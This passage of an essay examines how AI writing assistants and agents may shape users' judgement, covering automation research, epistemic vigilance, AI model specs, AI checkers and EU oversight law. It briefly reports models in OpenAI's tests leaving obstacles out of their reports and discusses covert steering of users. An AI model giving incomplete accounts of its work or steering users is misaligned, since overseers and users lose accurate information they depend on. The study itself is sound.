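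Guingrich and colleagues offer a theory without data of its own, and they say that the size and direction of the effects remain open questions. They argue that chatbots differ from books and search engines because they converse and adapt to each user, which friends also do. Their stronger point is that a handful of AI models advise millions of people. A slant in a popular model could therefore push many people the same way, while a friend's taste in supermarkets affects only a few households.

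### What the evidence from older machines supports

The evidence is strongest for the claims about monitoring and skill, and most of it comes from industrial plants and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that reuses Bainbridge's title, Strauch judged that the problems Bainbridge raised were still unresolved. He cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automated one.

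Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still read their instruments and steer well, even though many rarely practised without automation, so physical skills may last better than Bainbridge feared. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 avoided a significant error. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors.

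The researchers also made an altimeter give false readings after secretly switching off the system that would have warned of the fault. All 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but 12 of them still followed the faulty instrument until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Casner and colleagues had not tested the same pilots earlier, so the study can't show how much skill each of them had lost.

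Researchers disagree about how far the general pattern extends. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, found that as automation takes on more of a task, people do better while it works and worse when it fails. Specialists call this the lumberjack effect, since taller trees fall harder. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for it among expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and, as their title announces, didn't find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the study had not properly tested the prediction. ("DOA" is the degree of automation.)

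Extending these findings to AI assistants is an inference, and it is safer for some uses than for others. The half-hour limit on attention comes from studies of people watching displays where almost nothing happened. Someone who leaves an agent running and glances at it now and then is in a similar position. A writer using inline completion is not, because she constantly sees new suggestions and has to accept or ignore each one. The older research may also understate how hard errors are to notice. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and a false altitude reading at least conflicts with the other instruments, but a slanted phrase in a memo may not conflict with anything else on the page.

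Much of the argument also holds when users remember which ideas came from the AI. They can still tire of reviewing approvals and lose skills. The feedback loop can also continue, because the developer would still count careless approvals as successes. The first condition for belief offloading can hold even when users' dependence on the AI is explicit.

If users always remembered their sources, only the argument about hidden influence would fail, because the analyst could go back and question the cost comparison. An experiment showing that people remember their sources well would count against absorption, but it would barely weaken the argument about fatigue and lost skill.

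### Whether people will adapt

Mitchell and colleagues give three replies to the objection that these effects are real but modest and will shrink as people learn how far to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete.

They argue first that the tools are too different to compare. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorize, and following a plan as it unfolds is much more demanding than judging a document. This is a good answer for agents, but it leaves out autocomplete, the other half of the comparison and the tool most like the analyst's. The objection still applies to inline completion until somebody tests it.

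They also point to the growing number of people who report trouble staying attentive, and to a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. The reports they cite include a blog post and an anonymous Reddit comment. Such accounts can show that some people are struggling now, but not that they will still be struggling in five years.

Their third reply is that AI is changing too fast for people to adapt, and that some improvements make oversight harder. They cite research in which training models to reason better also made them more likely to invent tools or misuse real ones. This is the most persuasive of the three replies. People learned the weaknesses of search engines partly because they could open a bad result and see that it was bad, and because those weaknesses changed little over the years. An AI model's weaknesses can change with each release,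 and users may never discover the errors they missed.

People may also adapt in a way that doesn't help. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had already adapted to their agents, partly by treating passed tests as a guarantee. They could see every day that this saved time, but the faults that the tests missed might not appear until much later.

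## The view that people stay vigilant and the harm is overstated

Programmers who treat passed tests as a guarantee that code works have decided how much to check. Some psychologists think people constantly make such decisions about both people and machines, and make them well enough that the alarm about AI is exaggerated.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) set out the theory behind this view in *Epistemic Vigilance*. Speakers want to affect their listeners, whether or not what they say is true, while listeners usually want the truth. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until they no longer benefited from listening. People talk constantly, so listeners must be calibrating their trust well enough for communication to benefit both sides. Sperber and colleagues conclude that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others, which they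 call epistemic vigilance.

Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the paper, developed the argument in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He told the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a chimpanzee will generally ignore someone who points to help it find something, because chimpanzees have little reason to trust one another. Humans can accept far more information from others because they check it.

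Most of this checking is unconscious. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people keep track of one another's paths without thinking about it and pay closer attention when someone lurches towards them. People check whether a source is both competent and well disposed towards them. Joan may be a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. People also check the content against what they already believe. If a woman thinks Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells her he is 22, she has to doubt either Lucy or her own belief, since medical training takes years. This check takes little effort because it uses beliefs she has already called up to understand the sentence.

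Sperber and colleagues question whether people believe first and doubt later, as an older line of experiments seemed to show. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed people statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", people no longer accepted them automatically.

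On this view, the analyst's vigilance may have worked well. Transport departments normally consider cost per passenger, so the phrase fitted what she already believed. She would have rejected a suggestion that the case depended on the colour of the buses. People mostly accept suggestions that are close to what they already think, which limits how much a suggestion can change their views.

### Why sceptics doubt that AI will change many minds

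Mercier said in 2024 that he wasn't worried about language models making public debate worse. There are already more articles on any subject than anyone will read, so a propagandist who can produce another thousand still has to get people's attention. People also judge a claim by who vouches for it and whose reputation will suffer if it is false. In his view, the more common mistake is to reject good information. People who distrust vaccines, for instance, have usually heard the accurate account and rejected it.

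*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) makes a similar case about elections. It cites an analysis of 40 field experiments and nine new ones, in which campaign contact and advertising had no effect on average on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. Another campaign showed about 1.7 million voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news and tend to be too sceptical of true news.

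Some studies of AI also support this view. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026), Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues had 770 people talk repeatedly with one of four leading language models about polarizing topics, and many convictions changed little. The more susceptible participants trusted AI more and were more agreeable and extraverted. They also had a greater "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoyed thinking more, so thoughtful people may not be safe. The title of a 2025 British study gives another reassuring result: *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*.

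People also seem suspicious of AI companies' motives. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* describes "rampant speculation" among users who believed they had seen paid placements in ChatGPT's answers. These users were vigilant towards a source that might have something to sell, much like someone who doubts Joan when she is selling a print.

This argument is a strong answer to the fear that AI-written propaganda will swing elections, but it applies less well to the night bus example. Advertisements have to win the attention of people who would rather be doing something else, while inline completions appear where the writer is already looking. Mercier said that the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade far more of his readers if he could talk to each of them, but lacks the time. Chatbots remove much of that obstacle, because people start the conversations themselves.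 Mercier also said that he knew little about language models and might be underestimating them.

LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports that researchers who ran a large study of AI persuasion think the long, information-dense exchanges that persuade people most may be hard to achieve in real life. This is more reassuring about chatbots that make arguments than about software that suggests nine words without making one.

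Simon and Altay also accept that conversations with language models can change opinions, though they note that researchers paid the participants. They cite early evidence that the models persuade by giving facts, which would favour true claims. That evidence is now less reassuring, because a 2026 paper is titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Measuring how far opinions move requires experiments on the suggestions themselves.

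### Vigilance needs someone to be vigilant about

Sperber and colleagues say that the acts of communication that prompt a listener to work out what a speaker means also trigger vigilance. The grey text is an odd case because it continues the analyst's own sentence in her own document. For about a second, she can see that it comes from elsewhere and can be vigilant about it. Once she presses Tab, it no longer appears to be communication from someone else, so that trigger is gone.

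The sceptics' theory supports one step in the worry about absorption, that people give less scrutiny to what feels like their own. Mercier and Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved to persuade others and to judge their attempts to persuade. It should therefore be good at finding support for a person's own position and poor at finding fault with it, a bias psychologists have observed many times. If the analyst takes the cost framing for her own idea, she will use her reasoning to defend it.

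The check on content also has a gap, because it compares a claim only with the few beliefs that the claim brings to mind. "Cost per passenger" brings to mind budgets and daytime routes, and it fits her beliefs about both. She will notice that it conflicts with the thought about the hospital cleaners only if she is still thinking about them.

Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, responds directly to Mercier. He agrees that people are hard to deceive in conversation with one another, because listeners can weigh a confident speaker's interests and the speaker faces consequences for being wrong. But developers train language models towards what readers prefer, and readers prefer fluent, confident prose. The prose sounds trustworthy even when the content is wrong, and no speaker has staked a reputation on that particular claim. Kubsch concludes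 that people's vigilance still works, but the cues it relies on are no longer reliable.

Mercier could reply that the company has a reputation even if the model doesn't, which is a fair point about errors that customers discover. A company that invented passenger figures would soon hear about it from transport departments, but the analyst will never complain about a slant she mistook for her own opinion. *Caveat usor* (2023), a philosophical essay on trusting AI, defines vigilance as a readiness to suspend trust when signs of malfunction appear, without searching for them. Like the unconscious monitoring that Clark describes, this kind of vigilance works only when something visibly goes wrong.

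Two other papers go further. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) suggests that AI text may not trigger the mechanisms people evolved for judging human speakers, and *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) suggests that the qualities that make chatbots useful may let them get past those mechanisms without any deception. Both are hypotheses, and the suspicion about paid placements counts against the broadest version because it shows that people can be wary of a chatbot when they think about who runs it.

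### Ideas from books, teachers and colleagues

Sceptics can argue that people have always forgotten where their ideas came from, and that this hasn't ruined their judgement. Most people who believe that the continents move couldn't say who told them, though it was probably a teacher or a television programme, and the belief is no less sound for that. Colleagues pick up one another's phrases in meetings and repeat them a month later as their own. The complaint about secondhand thinking is also old. In 1690 the philosopher John Locke wrote that other people's opinions "floating" in our brains make us no more knowing, even when they happen to be true.

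This seems right, though incomplete. It shows that people ordinarily absorb ideas from others, and that forgetting where a thought came from is no cause for alarm by itself. But people cope with forgotten influences partly because different people have different ones. One official in the analyst's department may have picked up a habit of comparing costs from an old boss, while another may have learned to consider disabled passengers by working with them for years. Neither remembers where the habit came from, but when they discuss the night bus, each notices what the other has left out.

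If two people use the same assistant, it may nudge them in the same direction, and each will then take the other's agreement as confirmation. Kubsch makes a related point about science, which tolerates careless individuals because others can catch the errors they miss. That protection weakens when the same source has influenced everyone doing the checking.

Textbooks and national newspapers also reach millions of people, so scale alone doesn't set AI apart. But a slant is harder to find in an assistant than in a textbook, which critics can read and attack in public, because someone has to collect many of the assistant's suggestions and compare them.

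A shared influence might also be good. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes the philosopher Dan Williams, who calls language models "a technocratising force" that moves influence back towards experts after years in which social media moved it away. According to Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage*, Williams builds on the idea that language models are "epistemically converging", meaning they bring people's pictures of reality closer together. Convergence on expert opinion would be a gain on whether vaccines work, but less obviously so on whether a city should judge a night bus by its cost, because expertise in transport doesn't settle how much cleaners' journeys home should count.

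### The alarm about search engines and memory

Sceptics can also point out that people have heard this kind of warning before. Simon and Altay describe the fear of AI as part of what the psychologist Amy Orben calls a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", in which each new technology sets off the same overreaction.

The closest precedent is *Google Effects on Memory*, which Sparrow, Liu and Wegner published in *Science* in 2011. In their first experiment, people answered trivia questions and then named the colours in which words appeared. After hard questions, they were slower to name the colours of words about computers and search engines, as if not knowing an answer had made them think of looking it up. In another experiment, people typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who believed it would erase the statements later remembered more of them than those who believed it would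 save them. Press coverage turned these results into a claim that the internet was ruining memory.

*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018) repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, mostly with much larger samples. It failed to reproduce eight of the results, including the first one here, the effect on naming colours. The result about saved statements has fared better, but it depends on people perceiving the saving process as reliable, according to *Saved Information Is Remembered Less Well Than Deleted Information, If the Saving Process Is Perceived as Reliable* (Schooler and Storm, 2021).

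This history is a good reason to distrust a striking experiment about AI until someone has repeated it, but a weaker reason to think the worry about AI is mistaken. Some warnings about technology have held up quite well, such as Bainbridge's about monitoring automated plants. The condition that Schooler and Storm found also gives some cause for concern, because it suggests that people put less into memory once they have learned that a machine is dependable, and AI assistants are becoming more dependable. These experiments also concerned facts that people knew they had left in a computer, so they don't show whether people mistake a machine's knowledge for their own.

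### Deferring to a better judge

The sceptics' last argument accepts that people often follow AI without much scrutiny, but holds that they are frequently right to do so. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study that Microsoft AI published in *Science* that month, comparing its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The AI correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, correctly diagnosed 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47.

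Out of a hundred of the very hard cases, a physician working alone would get about 64 wrong and the AI about 17. Unless she can tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, she will do best by following it every time. If she overrules it whenever she disagrees, she will turn many right answers into wrong ones and harm her patients.

*"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (Stephens, 2026) quotes researchers who ran experiments on uncritical reliance on AI. They write that such surrender "is not inherently irrational", even though the AI in their experiments was wrong half the time. They add that the more people rely on AI, the more their performance depends on its quality.

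But an average doesn't show where the errors fall. If the 17 wrong diagnoses were scattered at random, the physician could do little about them, and following the AI would still be her best policy. Suppose instead that most of them involved one rare disease that the system always mistook for a common one. A specialist who knew about that disease could catch nearly all of them, but only if she was still checking the system's diagnoses. If every hospital used the same system and every physician deferred to it, patients with the disease would all get the same wrong diagnosis, and the system's excellent average would give nobody a reason to investigate.

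One AI system's success on a test also doesn't mean that another product will do as well. Kubsch cites an audit in which physicians judged 5 to 13 per cent of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe. A patient who hears that AI outperforms doctors may well not know which kind of system she is using.

Deferring to the AI can also be rational for each person and still defeat the purpose of human oversight. If a hospital keeps a physician in charge to catch the AI's errors, a physician who always agrees with the AI provides no protection, however sensible her reasons, and the hospital would need another way to find the 17 errors.

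The argument is weakest where accuracy can't be measured. A diagnosis eventually proves right or wrong, so researchers can find out who is the better judge. They have no way to establish that the software is right 83 per cent of the time about what a night bus is for. Deference in medicine is also usually open, whereas the analyst deferred without ever deciding to.

### What would vindicate the sceptics

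Studies of false headlines and campaign advertisements can't show whether people stay vigilant against AI suggestions, because these studies test people against messages that plainly come from someone else. The sceptics need evidence about suggestions that are slanted but not false and that appear while people are working.

Researchers could give several hundred officials a completion tool that covertly favours phrases about cost and ask them to write memos on services like the night bus. If their memos were no more concerned with cost than those of officials who wrote without the tool, Mercier would be right that people take from a message only what suits them. If the memos did shift, but shifted just as much when a named colleague suggested the same phrases in comments, the tool's influence would be real but no greater than a colleague's.

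The researchers could then ask the officials to criticize the cost framing. If those who had forgotten where it came from found as many faults in it as those who remembered, this would support the sceptics, because it would suggest that forgetting had not made the officials less critical. The sceptics' case would be stronger still if officials got better at noticing the tool's bias after a year of using it, as people once learned to recognize a bad search result.

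The case for deference needs results broken down by type of error. It would be much stronger if physicians who usually followed the AI still caught its recurring mistakes, because achieving high average accuracy would then no longer mean sacrificing the patients the AI most predictably fails.

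## The view that safety should not depend on the user noticing

If a hospital can't count on its physicians to catch an AI system's recurring mistakes, it needs a safeguard that works when they miss them. The same is true of the transport department, where the analyst was trying to finish a memo and nobody had asked her to check the nine words of grey suggested text for bias. On this view, someone in her position should not be the main protection against bad AI output, however careful she is.

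People who hold this view disagree about where the protection should go. Some researchers would build it into the way a person and an AI work together. AI companies write rules meant to make the assistant respect its users' judgement. Another proposal is to have someone outside the task check the result, without changing the user or the assistant.

### Designing for the pair

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, use the extended mind thesis to argue that designers should aim for safety in the person and the AI taken together. In their view, the usual approach in AI safety, which treats the AI as a separate agent that people must constrain, stops making sense once the AI shapes what a person pays attention to and which options she considers, because the AI then helps form the goals it is supposed to serve.

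They think such a pair should work by co-regulation, in which the person and the AI continually shape each other's thinking and neither fully controls what the pair ends up believing. Each does what the other does badly. The person sets goals, weighs values and interprets the situation, while the AI finds patterns in large amounts of data, estimates probabilities and explores alternatives. For the night bus, the software might work out how many cleaners would be left without a way home if the route closed, while the analyst would finish the sentence "The case for keeping the route depends on..."

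Gutoreva and colleagues say that simple forms of co-regulation already exist. In neurofeedback, equipment measures a person's brain activity and shows it to her as it happens, so she can learn to change it. Some health apps estimate how receptive a user is before offering help. A similar completion tool might hold back its suggestions while a writer is still deciding what her memo is about.

In 2000 the psychologist Parasuraman and his colleagues proposed improving supervision by choosing a suitable level of automation for each task and helping people trust machines to the right degree. Gutoreva and colleagues object that this assumes the supervisor can always take back control, an assumption that fails when a tool "begins restructuring the very cognitive strategies" she would use to supervise it. The analyst who has learned to think in terms of cost per user is an example. The problem is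 as serious for co-regulation as for supervision, because the analyst's half of the mutual constraint depends on the same altered judgement.

The paper promises design principles for engineers and governing bodies, but offers scattered suggestions rather than a specification. It says an AI system should justify its answers, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources. The system should also show where information came from when it can, let users see what it is focusing on, and prompt them to verify when the stakes are high. Most of these are changes to the interface, and several still depend on the user noticing. A prompt to verify helps only if the user verifies, and a completion tool working from half a sentence can't easily tell that the stakes are high. Dividing the work in advance looks more promising, because it would keep the software out of the framing without relying on the analyst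 to notice anything.

Critics might also object that people coordinate by adapting to one another at a similar pace, whereas a person and an AI adapt at different paces. Gutoreva and colleagues reply that people often work well with unequal partners, as experts do with novices. That is true, but the expert can usually tell when the pair is going wrong. Cursor's completion model already adapts to its users while they adapt to it, and nothing ensures that they converge on something sensible.

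### Whether the pair can detect its own failures

Gutoreva and colleagues suggest two ways to measure how closely a person and an AI are coupled. One is mutual information, a quantity from information theory that captures how much one series of choices reveals about another. If *h* is the framing the analyst chooses for a memo and *a* is the framing the software suggests, the mutual information is

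*I*(*H*; *A*) = Σ *p*(*h*, *a*) log₂ [*p*(*h*, *a*) / (*p*(*h*) *p*(*a*))],

summed over all the combinations of *h* and *a*.

Suppose she frames half her memos around cost and half around riders, and the software's suggestions also split evenly. If her choices have nothing to do with the suggestions, the mutual information is 0. If they match every time, it is 1 bit, the maximum in this case. But it would also be 1 bit if the software had learned her habits and was following her, or if she always chose the opposite of what it suggested. Swapping *h* and *a* leaves the formula unchanged, so the number can't show whether the software is influencing her or she is influencing it. It also can't show whether cost was the right framing.

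The other measure is how far a person's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. This would be more informative if the analyst wrote some of the memos without the AI, because those memos would show roughly what the analyst would have concluded alone. Someone other than the analyst and the AI would have to set up the comparison. A large departure isn't necessarily good, because the AI may be the better judge.

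Gutoreva and colleagues also borrow a distinction between relying on an AI too much or too little overall and relying on it in the wrong cases. Suppose the AI's judgment is better in 70 cases out of 100 and a physician's is better in the other 30. If she follows the AI in 70 cases, she relies on it the right amount overall. But if she picks those 70 at random, she will on average follow it in 21 cases where her own judgment was better and overrule it in 21 where the AI's was better. The distinction is useful for describing failure, but it can be applied only where someone eventually learns the right answers.

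None of this gives the user and the software a built-in warning when something goes wrong. If a writer's software shares her slant, its suggestions will rarely conflict with her views, and she will probably take this as a sign that it is working well. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework and that measuring co-regulation is an open challenge, which is in tension with their conclusion that designers can specify it in terms of "measurable epistemic outcomes".

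### Rules for the assistant

If the user and the assistant can't tell that they have gone wrong, the assistant could at least avoid leading the user astray. AI developers now publish long documents describing how they want their models to behave, and train the models to match.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Anthropic's Claude models not to foster reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply supply it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. The constitution also asks Claude to protect users' epistemic autonomy, their ability to reason and reach conclusions for themselves. It treats an influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has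 gone wrong.

These tests are sensible for influence that somebody knows about. On reflection, the analyst would surely endorse letting software finish her sentences. She might well object to letting it determine what the memo was about, but she doesn't know it did. The disclosure test has a similar gap, because a model can't disclose a slant it hasn't detected in its own output.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) addresses steering more directly. It says that the assistant "must never attempt to steer the user in pursuit of an agenda", and it lists "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as a possible form of steering. The cost framing was selective emphasis, but the rule concerns the assistant's own agenda, and a habit of using budget language picked up in training is hardly an agenda. The companion rule, that the assistant should take an objective point of view by default, fits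 the case better. Both rules appear in the October 2025 edition. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026, and the summaries in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to either rule.

The default of objectivity is weaker than the ban on having an agenda because businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can override it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so when a user asks for its view. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. The company is stricter about its own product, ChatGPT, where outside customization must not introduce biases or omissions that could undermine a user's ability to form an informed opinion. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it also commits not to use its own hidden instructions to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity.

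Anthropic gives businesses similar freedom. Claude should generally follow an unusual instruction if it plausibly has a legitimate business reason, as a new employee would. For example, an airline might tell Claude not to discuss the weather so that customers don't mistake its remarks for advice about delays. Anthropic also gives users some protections that a business can't remove. But an instruction from the transport department's finance office telling the writing assistant to emphasize value for money would look like an ordinary business instruction, and the analyst might never see it.

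A deeper difficulty is that protecting a user's judgement can require influencing it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier edition, says that models should avoid steering users with an agenda and also "give critical feedback when appropriate". If a chatbot had asked the analyst about the people who ride the bus, it would have both helped and steered her. In conversation, a model can handle this by presenting several sides, as it does in the Model Spec's example about whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. A suggestion of nine grey words is too short for that. Perhaps no neutral phrase could have completed the analyst's sentence, in which case it would have been best to suggest nothing.

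The rules may not apply to the software she was using. The introduction to *Claude's Constitution* says the document covers Anthropic's mainline, general-access models and that some specialized models don't fully fit it. The Model Spec describes an assistant that takes part in conversations. A company that trains its own small model to complete sentences, as Cursor does for code, may have no published rules about steering.

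### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI says in the Model Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals, and promises to report departures in the safety documents it publishes with its models.

*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed an earlier constitution 84 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the Model Spec 79 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 did worse on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation, although OpenAI's models tended to be better at presenting varied political opinions. The two averages measure compliance with different documents, so they don't show which model treats users better. They are also out of date, because OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT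 in February 2026 and Anthropic's present constitution is newer than the audit.

The Model Spec says that by default an assistant should not deliberately withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol left obstacles out of their reports. The omissions may not have been deliberate, but either way a user would not learn about the obstacles from the reports.

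An audit can also miss the conversations that matter. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75 per cent of American conversations in its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01 per cent asked Claude whom or what to vote for. A rule against recommending candidates would therefore affect very few conversations. Far more people were following the news or asking where candidates stood, and a slant in those answers would lie in what information they included.

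The companies also have their own interests. Shany argues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution leaves open what happens when Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with its commitment to being trustworthy. One of his examples is a user who wants to compare Claude with a competitor's product. Such a user would have particular reason to want a check that Anthropic didn't design.

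### Checking from outside the task

A colleague who reviews the memo has an advantage over the analyst, even if he is no more skilled and works no harder, because he wasn't there when the grey text appeared and it didn't displace a thought he was still forming. He would gain most from this if he wrote down what he thought the decision depended on before reading the memo. If he reads the memo first, he will take in its framing before forming his own, much as the analyst took in the software's.

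Reviewers are expensive, so the department can't assign one to every document. A second AI could read them all without getting tired. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticize computer code that another model had written. On code with naturally occurring errors, human judges preferred the model's criticisms to those of human reviewers 63 per cent of the time. But the model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it found about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer false ones.

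A checker helps less if it misses the same things as the person or system it is checking. Suppose analysts miss 40 of every 100 slanted memos, and a second AI, working alone, misses 25. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, about 10 memos get past both. If the analysts also miss every memo the AI misses, 25 get through.

Engineers have long known not to assume that misses are independent. In a 1986 experiment by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson, students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. Across a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than independent faults would explain. Kim, Garg and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate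 models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them, so buying the checker from another company gives less protection than one might expect.

Human reviewers can share blind spots too, especially if they use the same completion tool. A better reviewer would be someone whose habits come from different work, such as a night-shift supervisor at the hospital, who wouldn't need training in automation bias to ask about the cleaners.

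False alarms are a further drawback of using an AI checker. If 20 of the department's 1,000 memos are slanted, and the checker catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the others, it will flag 18 slanted memos and 98 sound ones. Fewer than one warning in six will be right. Whoever reads the warnings will soon learn that most are mistaken, and may start dismissing them as quickly as users approve an AI agent's requests.

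Someone also has to evaluate the checker. The audit in *SpecEval*, for example, used AI models, including the developers' own, to judge whether answers complied. If a company's models make the same mistake about what counts as manipulation, the judge will pass answers it should fail, and a second judge would need to be evaluated too.

The department could partly address this regress by slipping memos with a known slant into the pile and counting how many the checker catches, which is much easier than finding unknown slants in real memos. It would need a few people who could still recognize a slant without help, but they could do the work when they were rested and had no memo of their own to finish. The test would cover only the kinds of slant that somebody had thought to plant. A department that worried only about party politics could run it every month and never learn whether the checker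 misses memos slanted toward cost per passenger.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks of people

Human oversight is still central to European law on AI. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must be proportionate to those risks, the system's autonomy and the context in which people use it. The supplier can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the organization that uses it, or do both.

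The system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, decide not to use the system at all, and stop it safely. The system must also enable them to remain aware that they may rely on it automatically or too much, especially when it gives information or recommendations for a decision that a person will make. The article uses the term "automation bias" for this tendency. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in the work.

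The law therefore places much of the duty on the supplier rather than leaving it all to the user. But being aware of automation bias is different from resisting it. A physician could know all about it, agree with the AI every time, and still have everything this provision requires her supplier to give her. Article 14 also doesn't address absorption, and it assumes that the overseer is separate enough from the system to monitor it, which Gutoreva and colleagues reject.

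Article 14 comes closest to outside checking in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, though some uses in policing, migration and border control are exempt. The second check makes it less likely that a mistake gets through because one operator is tired. The protection is weaker if both people compare the same two blurred photographs already knowing that the system has matched them.

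The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these requirements from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, education and policing, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Article 14 would not cover the analyst's word processor on either timetable, because the Act does not class helping an official write a memo about a bus route as a high-risk use.

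## Do people forget which ideas came from the AI?

A person can be wary of an AI's phrase only while she knows it came from the AI. When the councillor questioned her two weeks after she pressed Tab, the analyst believed she had thought about the night bus in terms of cost from the start. Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake for decades, mostly in people who took ideas from one another, and some have recently begun to test whether people also make it with ideas from AI.

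The standard explanation, from *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993), is that people infer a memory's source from its qualities, because the memory doesn't include a record of where it came from. Someone who remembers a colleague's voice and the room they were sitting in will probably conclude that the colleague made the suggestion, while someone who remembers the effort of working an idea out will probably conclude that it was their own. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, gives the everyday example of people deciding whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it.

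When these qualities are faint or fit either source, people rely on cruder signs, such as how familiar an idea feels or how easily it comes to mind. An idea that comes to mind easily can feel like one's own.

Inline completion removes most clues to where an idea came from, since an accepted phrase looks like the rest of the writer's sentence. The analyst should still have had one clue, that she had made no effort to produce those nine words. But she then spent an afternoon finding figures and answering objections, so she would later remember putting a lot of effort into the idea.

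### Claiming other people's ideas

Psychologists use the terms "cryptomnesia" and "unconscious plagiarism" for presenting another person's idea as your own without realizing it. In the usual experiment, based on a design that Brown and Murphy published in 1989, people in a group take turns suggesting solutions to a problem, and later each tries to list only their own. According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018), Brown and Murphy's participants claimed other people's ideas in 3 to 9 per cent of cases. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of this research, concluded that source monitoring was the most plausible explanation.

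People mistook a machine's ideas for their own long before chatbots. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), participants took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and then plagiarized substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. The two studies used different tasks, so the higher rate doesn't show that a computer's contributions are harder to keep track of than a person's.

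What people do with an idea after hearing it can affect whether they later remember it as their own. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, had students in groups suggest new uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. The students then wrote three improvements to each of some ideas, imagined others, and did nothing with the rest. A week later, they tried to recall their own suggestions. On average, a student wrongly claimed about 1.4 ideas from each set she had improved, compared with 0.5 from the set she had imagined and 0.3 from the set she had left alone. The sets were the same size.

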